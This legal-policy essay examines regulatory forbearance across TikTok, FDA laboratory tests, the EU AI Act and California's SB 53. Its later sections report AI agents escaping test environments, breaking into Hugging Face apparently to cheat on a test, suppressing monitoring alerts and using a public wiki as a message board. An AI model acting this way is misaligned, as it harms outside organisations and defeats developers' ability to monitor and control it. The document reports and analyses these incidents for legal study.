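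On January 20 the new president, Donald Trump, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The service was already back online, but Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok* reports that the app did not return to Apple's and Google's stores until February 13, reportedly because the companies still worried about liability. Their caution made sense, because even a one in 1,000 chance of the full penalty has an expected cost of $850 million, probably much more than either company would earn from TikTok in a few weeks. The department gave them private assurances before the app returned. In an early letter to Apple, Attorney General Pam Bondi reaffirmed that the department would carry out the president's order.

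On April 5, after the president extended the delay, Bondi wrote to the companies again. Her letters, in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), went much further than a promise not to enforce the law. She told each company that it had "committed no violation" and owed nothing, because the law should not be read to interfere with the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. She also told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims the United States might have against them. Her letters that day to Amazon and Microsoft did not include that release.

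The claim that nobody had broken the law may have been meant to strengthen the companies' defense. As the chemical company's case showed, courts are more willing to protect people whom officials misled about the law's meaning than people who knowingly broke it. But a court could doubt that Apple's and Google's lawyers were misled about a law that Congress had just passed and the Supreme Court had just upheld. Rozenshtein (2025), a legal scholar writing for Lawfare, called the department's reasoning a radical theory that would let presidents nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they are inconvenient.

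The release protects the companies better, because the attorney general has broad power to settle the government's claims. But a settlement normally ends a dispute in return for something, and the letters mention no pending case and nothing that Apple or Google gave up. A later attorney general might argue that the release was an attempt to suspend a statute. The companies would reply that the government had invited them to act and could not fairly punish them for it. Under Price's test, the threat to the separation of powers is about as serious as it could be, but the written invitation also makes it unusually clear that a penalty would be unfair.

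A later government would have time to try bringing a case. The general federal time limit for civil penalties is five years, so it would have until January 2030 to sue over conduct in January 2025. The next presidential term begins a year earlier, in January 2029.

After further extensions, the president approved a plan in September 2025 to transfer TikTok's American business to a joint venture. The deal closed in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture. If the deal satisfies the law, as the president determined, companies can now serve TikTok lawfully. The deal did not change what the law required during the preceding year, and the companies still depend on the letters for that period.

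The letters also did not protect the companies from suits by their own shareholders. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the department promised to defend that exclusive power in court if necessary. But according to PhoneArena's *Apple, T-Mobile and Google face billions in civil penalties over TikTok*, a shareholder sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, to learn why it had restored the app despite a possible $850 billion liability. The shareholder could ask whether the company's managers had taken a reckless risk without trying to enforce the TikTok law.

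### Whether an unused power disappears

In the early 1870s Washington, D.C., made it a crime for restaurants to refuse customers because of their race. Officials then left the laws unenforced for about 75 years. When the city prosecuted a restaurant chain, the company argued that the laws had lapsed. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1953, holding that the executive does not repeal a law by failing to enforce it. (West Virginia's courts are an unusual exception. They can void an old criminal ban that people break openly and officials conspicuously ignore.)

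The Supreme Court had taken the same view of regulators' powers in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), writing that they are "not lost by being allowed to lie dormant". But it added that long disuse may be a reason to look closely at whether the power ever existed.

Laboratory-developed tests prompted that kind of scrutiny. These are medical tests, such as some genetic tests for cancer, that a laboratory designs and performs itself. Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976, and the agency came to assert that these tests were devices. But for decades it left most of them alone and focused on test kits that companies sold to laboratories or the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. Laboratories had to follow separate quality rules that the federal Medicare agency administers.

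In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end this forbearance in stages. The rule added ten words to a definition to make clear that a product could be a regulated test "when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The agency estimated that the change affected nearly 80,000 existing tests at about 1,200 laboratories. Trade groups sued in federal court in Texas. In its brief, the FDA (2024) argued that the statute's text gave it the power to regulate these tests and that it had read the statute that way for decades.

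On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan struck down the rule. He held that a device is a physical product, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a service that trained professionals perform. Congress had also regulated laboratories under a separate law and assigned a different agency to supervise them. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge had to interpret the statute himself, and the FDA's repeated claims of authority did not persuade him.

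The FDA's past inaction supported this reasoning indirectly. Jordan wrote that the agency's claim conflicted with basic principles of interpretation, common sense and long-standing industry practice. That practice had grown up under the agency's forbearance. But he held that Congress had never granted the FDA the power, not that the agency had lost it by leaving it unused. On that reasoning, decades of forbearance would not have protected the laboratories if the statute had plainly covered their tests.

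Levenson (2025) reports that the government decided not to appeal. The FDA restored the old wording that September, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests* page. One trial judge's reading does not bind other courts, so the FDA could try again later, but it would have to write a new rule and explain why the Texas court was wrong.

The best-known precedent is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, nicotine, and the Supreme Court ruled against it 5–4. As in the laboratory case, the agency was claiming authority over a large industry that it had left alone for generations. But the FDA had told Congress repeatedly since 1914 that it had no general authority over tobacco, whereas it had asserted authority over laboratory tests and chosen not to use it.

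Congress had relied on the FDA's statements about tobacco. Since 1965 it had passed six laws on matters such as warning labels and advertising, and the Court concluded that together they left no room for the FDA to regulate cigarettes under its general powers. The Court also reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, which Congress clearly did not want. The majority accepted that an agency can change its position. It said it was relying on the laws Congress had passed on the assumption that the FDA lacked this power, not on Congress's mere failure to act. In 2009 Congress reversed the result by giving the FDA explicit authority over tobacco.

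### What a company can safely infer

An American company can usually assume that outsiders will not force a silent regulator to act if the statute leaves the regulator a choice. That assumption may not hold if the statute says the regulator "shall" act. It is much weaker in the EU, where a data protection complaint can bring the matter before a court within months.

Silence is also reasonable evidence of what the law means, though only if the text is open to more than one reading and the regulator knew what the industry was doing. Drug companies and laboratories could meet both conditions, but the makers of unapproved colchicine could not, because the law clearly required approval. The FDA eventually ordered their products off the market. A company that finds its practice convenient will be tempted to see ambiguity where there is none, so it should ask whether its reading would persuade a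 judge who did not know about the regulator's silence.

A regulator's restraint does not bind private plaintiffs. The sales representatives sued their employers over overtime before the Department of Labor had brought any case. A company with a no-action letter can still face private lawsuits, and the Schenker judgment shows that even a favorable ruling may not bind an authority that did not make it.

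Time limits protect a company more reliably than a regulator's silence does. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the five-year period for civil penalties starts at the violation, even in a fraud case where the regulator discovers it later. A company that broke a federal rule in December 2026 and then stopped would generally be safe from civil penalties by the end of 2031, nearly three years into the next presidential term. If it kept breaking the rule, each new violation would start its own five-year period.

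## The European Union: a year without enforcement, then the first requests

In most of the cases so far, regulators had powers they did not use, but the European Commission had to wait for its powers under the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on developers of what it calls general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Those duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not formally investigate or fine the developers until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal questions three weeks later, and by early December it had fined nobody.

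### Duties, dates and powers

The 2025 date applies only to models released since then. Developers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If a developer released one model in June 2025 and another that September, it initially owed the required documents only for the September model.

Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act also requires developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm), to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*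 (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

The Commission supervises these developers itself, through its AI Office. It has four main powers:

| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Asking a developer for documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing a model, or having independent experts test it, with access that can extend to the source code |
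| Measures (Article 93) | Requiring a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For any company with turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignoring a request for information. This appears to be a mistake, because the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets the same maximum for all these breaches.

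### The promise to companies that signed the Code

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer must show that it complies with the Act, either by following the Code or in some other way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Christoph, and Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The Commission said it would place more trust in signatories and that other developers could expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. It must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine (European Commission, *Article 101*).

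The Commission also promised signatories that, for the first year, it would not reprimand them for violating the Act if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. It would instead treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply. From August 2026, it would enforce the rules in full, with fines.

This was announced forbearance, but it gave signatories little that other developers lacked, because the Commission could not fine anyone that year. The promise would matter mainly if the Commission later wanted to punish a signatory for something it had done in those twelve months. The signatory, unlike Meta, could then argue that the competent authority had given it the kind of precise assurance that Schenker, the freight company, had lacked.

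The year without enforcement gave developers no evidence of how active the AI Office would be, because the EU's legislature, not the office, had set that delay in the Act's timetable.

The AI Office was in contact with developers throughout and held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Wilson Sonsini says these are still the office's preferred first step when it has questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, describes the approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outsiders had to judge compliance from what developers published.

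### What developers published without a threat of fines

The duty to summarize training content is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the developer has to publish the summary. The AI Office issued a six-page template for it in July 2025. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, users' data, synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries with search engines and chatbots, and on the pages where developers describe their models and legal compliance. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. A wider search turned up four, along with a Microsoft document that resembled the template but did not mention the Act. They graded all five on up to 242 points:

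| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it trained on public datasets by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

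The search could have missed some summaries, since the Act requires developers to publish them alongside the model and there is no central register. Developers also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. But many large developers had released new models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were still working to understand the requirements.

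The developers that did publish had less to lose by doing so. Apertus, SmolLM3 and Bielik come from projects that share their work openly, and Bria trains only on licensed material, for which the template requires little detail. A company being sued by copyright owners has more reason to hesitate, because a detailed summary could help the owners' case. New York employers had a similar reason to withhold their bias audits. The study did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that developers could wait until August 2026 without risking a fine.

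Smaller developers also said little about the Act. In November 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) reported that explicit references to it were still rare on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Some developers claimed on their model pages that the Act did not apply because the model was not general-purpose. Others claimed compliance or passed responsibility to the model's users, and mostly addressed who was responsible rather than how the model complied. The scarcity of references is weak evidence of a breach, since many models on the platform may fall outside these duties.

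Even a complete set of summaries would have limits. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of what went into a dataset leaves out the practices, standards and reasoning behind it.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler. Two days later the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

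The requests went to two groups of recipients, which some later reports conflate. Euractiv reported that questions about copyright went to more than 30 developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions on the subject. Separate questions about safety went to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not say how many or which. The Commission asked this second group how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

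Virkkunen said that some developers had received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact. The recipients were therefore not necessarily the worst offenders. A developer that received nothing in August might have satisfied the AI Office, or might have been answering the same questions in private.

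The requests showed every developer that the office was active. In the invented example of the quiet regulator, one public action was enough to prove that, and here more than 30 companies heard from the office within a month. Developers with missing summaries also learned from the requests that the office had noticed, as with the FDA's reminders about trial results. The requests could not show whether the Commission would impose a fine.

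The AI Office has also made it easier for others to report breaches. It opened one channel for complaints about AI systems it supervises, another for whistleblowers, and a third for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies are well placed to notice when a developer withholds the technical information it owes them. If a complaint from one of them leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear that company before closing the proceedings.

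### From a simple request to a fine

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. The company must answer if the Commission demands the information by formal decision.

The AI Act does not draw that line as clearly. Article 101 allows a fine when a developer fails to comply with a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it doesn't mention two kinds of request. But Euractiv reports that the Commission sends a new request if the first goes unanswered, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A developer that ignored the August letter could probably expect another chance, but one that sent a misleading answer might not get one.

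The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the procedure for the later stages. If the Commission wants to test a model, it adopts a decision that specifies the kind of access and a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and for as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

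Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Many cases may end without a fine, because the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer and make the developer's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

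Time limits protect developers less than they protect companies facing civil penalties in the United States. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or from the end of a continuing breach, but each request for information about the breach restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a developer's breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission requested information about it that October, the Commission could fine the developer until October 2031, and further requests could extend that to September 2036.

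### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model accessed three outside organizations without permission. At a press briefing on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He also called the AI Act "fully enforced", although some of its main duties did not yet apply.

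The Commission had already received an incident report from OpenAI about another case, in which the company's agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Cornelißen, The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on September 5. Regnier would not say when the Commission received OpenAI's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

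The AI Office sent formal requests to the two companies in October. The news agency dpa-AFX reported them by October 9 in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), several days before Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought them wider attention. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article, the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Both companies thus soon received formal requests despite their close contact with the regulator.

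By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where needed.

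On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, it had not opened proceedings.

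That pace is normal for the Commission. The Digital Services Act's rules for large online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened its first proceedings under them, against X, that December and fined X €120 million two years later. A developer that sees no fine under the AI Act by the end of 2027 will therefore have learned little about whether one is coming. The AI Office may be slower still. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and says few outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models.

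### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Both incidents happened while the companies were testing models, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought its drafters had never imagined agents escaping during a test.

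An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when the OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but doesn't show that this law holds them responsible. The exemption depends on whether a model has been put on the market, and breaking into another company's computers doesn't obviously put it there. The Commission has a better argument in the extra duties for advanced models, which require a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg seem to have meant something similar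 when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

That argument is strongest if the escaped model later went on sale in the EU, because the company would then have had to account for how it developed the model. If the company never released the model, the exemption seems to cover it, unless the incident also exposed weak safeguards around models the company does sell.

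OpenAI could also object that the Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission could avoid this problem by focusing on failures that continued after August 2, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company was still using. Neither objection would excuse a misleading answer to the Commission's questions, which is a separate ground for a fine.

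If the Commission drops the matter without explanation, developers will not know whether it was satisfied with the answers or doubted its legal authority. They would be tempted to assume it doubted its authority and to treat internal testing as outside the Act's scope. If the Commission instead published a decision that the exemption applies, legislators would at least know what they need to change.

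### Other delays under the Act, and South Korea's

Other parts of the AI Act have followed different timetables:

| Rules | Duties apply from | Fines possible from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | AI Office |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | Same date | National authorities |
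| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | Same date | National authorities |

The bans cover systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or unfairly score them in ways that threaten their rights. They carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. But for the most part a country could enforce them only once it had appointed an authority, and several governments missed the August 2025 deadline to do so. A year later, the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint authorities properly and give them enough resources. It also said enforcement of the bans began in August 2026, when the AI Office took over part of the work.

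A company in a country with no authority could not tell from the lack of cases how strict the eventual regulator would be. The practice was illegal in the meantime.

The high-risk duties are different because legislators postponed the duties themselves, so companies can wait without breaking the rules. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law just before most of the duties were due to begin. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. A company that had prepared for the original date had spent its money at least 16 months early, and it may prepare later next time. Developers of general-purpose models would be wrong to expect a similar delay, because the amendment did not change their dates and the AI Office began using its powers within weeks of receiving them.

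South Korea also delayed fines, but did not set an end date. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced that it would generally not impose them for at least a year. This was fully announced forbearance, because the Korean government already had the power to fine companies, which the Commission lacked in its first year. Developers in the EU knew that any inaction after August 2026 was the Commission's choice. But because the Korean government said "at least" a year, companies there will not know whether the grace period is still running if it imposes no fines in the spring of 2027 and says nothing more.

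## California: a frontier AI law and a lawsuit under older laws

California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could seek penalties under it from that day. Within six weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. Bonta has not said publicly whether he agrees. In November he sued OpenAI over a later incident, but the caption of his complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53.

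### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests its models for catastrophic risk, addresses the risks it finds, and manages the risks of using the models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

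The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets large developers choose their own safeguards, but each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer can change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It therefore breaks this part of the law only by departing from commitments that it wrote and could have changed.

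Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework.

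Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California Legislature called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that an earlier version allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators also added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and then removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS. SB 53 gives no official a specific power to inspect a developer or test a model, whereas the EU's AI Office has such powers.

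### The first allegation

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, a safety report for a new coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argued that the High rating triggered safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s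 new AI safety law*. In the statements Nolan reported, OpenAI did not argue that the framework fell outside SB 53.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises not to deploy a High model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The dispute was over which risks count when the model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI's own staff are using it:

| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
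|---|---|---|
| What triggers the extra safeguards | A High cybersecurity rating | A High rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex met that test | Yes, because OpenAI rated it High | No, because substitute tests and expert judgment found no such autonomy |
| Whether the wording was clear | If not, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release | It was ambiguous, and a future version would be more explicit |

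The Midas Project has the better reading. OpenAI itself wrote that its wording "could give the impression" that any High rating in cybersecurity was enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from April 2025, had listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating whenever OpenAI used such a model internally on a large scale, and did not mention autonomy as a condition. But the summary included the word "probably", so even a careful reader with no stake in the dispute had some doubt.

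OpenAI was also cautious about cybersecurity but not about long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy either, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards for that ability off.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's safety report contains much of the proof. The company wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which did not prevent harm well enough for the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. It could have avoided the problem by amending the framework and publishing its reasons, which SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained its "intended meaning" in a note near the end of the safety report.

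### No answer from the attorney general

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December it had announced no finding, penalty or case on the allegation. That silence has several possible explanations:

- Bonta agrees with OpenAI's reading.
- He thinks OpenAI broke its promise, but doubts that a court would penalize a company over an ambiguous sentence.
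- He does not think a penalty of at most $1 million per violation is worth a long case.
- His office is still investigating in confidence.
- His office has folded the complaint into the larger investigation that followed the break-in in July.

There is a little evidence for the last of these. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in its introduction that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though that passage does not name the policies.

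When New York City left its hiring law unenforced, officials often could not tell whether an employer had broken it. In California, the main facts were public within a week, and the disagreement was largely about the wording of OpenAI's framework. Bonta could have said how he would read such wording in future without revealing anything about OpenAI. Another developer with an unclear sentence in its framework does not know whether the state will hold it to the stricter reading. The Midas Project cannot find out by suing, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

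### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped through it, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information to help them cheat on the test. According to the state's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it.

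SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition has four alternatives:

| Critical safety incident | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
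| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not, because no known harm approached 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, for lack of an injury |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

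The fourth alternative excludes anything that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, so the exclusion may not apply. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all, since escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deception. Other events fit the fourth alternative better. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

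A break-in during internal testing can be a critical safety incident in California, whereas in the EU the testing exemption may put it outside the AI Act altogether. But California's definition has a large gap. If an agent broke into hundreds of companies and did $900 million of damage, its developer might have nothing to report if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived the developer.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries starting in January 2027, but they will not include names.

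A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework looks stronger. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several safety experts thought the July models had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). But the definition of Critical refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, conceded that the flaws in this attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

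Johnston also returned to his February complaint. OpenAI had responded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The July models had reportedly worked autonomously for days, so under OpenAI's reading they seem to have needed the safeguards against misalignment.

### The investigations and the lawsuit

On August 3, fifteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, saying that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and to stop running such hacking tests until it could show that it controlled them.

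Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California opened its own investigation after the attack. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

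Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI deceived the public when it promised secure test environments and constant monitoring, and that its testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

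OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The argument that other labs face the same challenge is unlikely to help OpenAI much in court. A similar argument from Arete, the brokerage that had not kept its employees' texts, did not persuade the judge.

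### Why the state led with older laws

SB 53 may still matter in the case. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, and a practice can be unlawful because it violates another statute. The state could therefore use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim without naming SB 53 in the caption. However, neither the complaint's opening paragraphs nor *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions SB 53.

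The limits of SB 53's coverage partly explain why the law is missing from the lawsuit's caption. The July break-in fits the definition of a critical safety incident badly, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would be weak. To use SB 53, the state might also have to show that the experimental models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which outsiders cannot check. But the duty to follow a published framework extends to internal use, so coverage alone doesn't explain the omission.

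The difference in remedies matters more. SB 53 provides only for a penalty against a developer that ignores its own framework. Even if each of 80 incidents were a separate violation and drew the maximum, OpenAI would owe $80 million, about 0.01% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under the older laws, the state can ask for an order requiring the company to change how it tests its models, which could cost it far more.

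Still, the state could have sued under all three laws at once. Its reason for keeping SB 53 out of the foreground may be that an SB 53 claim is hard to prove. The state would have to establish what an ambiguous framework required and then what OpenAI did, which is the information it accuses OpenAI of withholding. To prove deception, it can begin with OpenAI's public promises and the fact that its agents escaped. (The nuisance claim has its own difficulty, since the state must persuade a judge that careless software testing endangers the public at large.)

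Federal politics could be another reason. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 expressly states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A case based on SB 53 might therefore fail partway through, while claims under general laws on deception and nuisance would be more likely to survive.

The lawsuit does not show that SB 53 has failed. The legislature wrote that the duties in SB 53 add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, so it expected cases like this one. Remedies and proof together seem to best explain why the suit relies on older laws, and both come from SB 53's design. Legislators chose a modest penalty and let each company write its own standard, so a prosecutor pursuing a serious incident had stronger tools in the older laws.

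A developer's risk of enforcement was never limited to SB 53. A company that relaxed its testing because it found no SB 53 cases would have misjudged the likelihood of enforcement by Bonta's office.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, a month after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to tighten cybersecurity throughout development. A year earlier, it had lobbied against the bill, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

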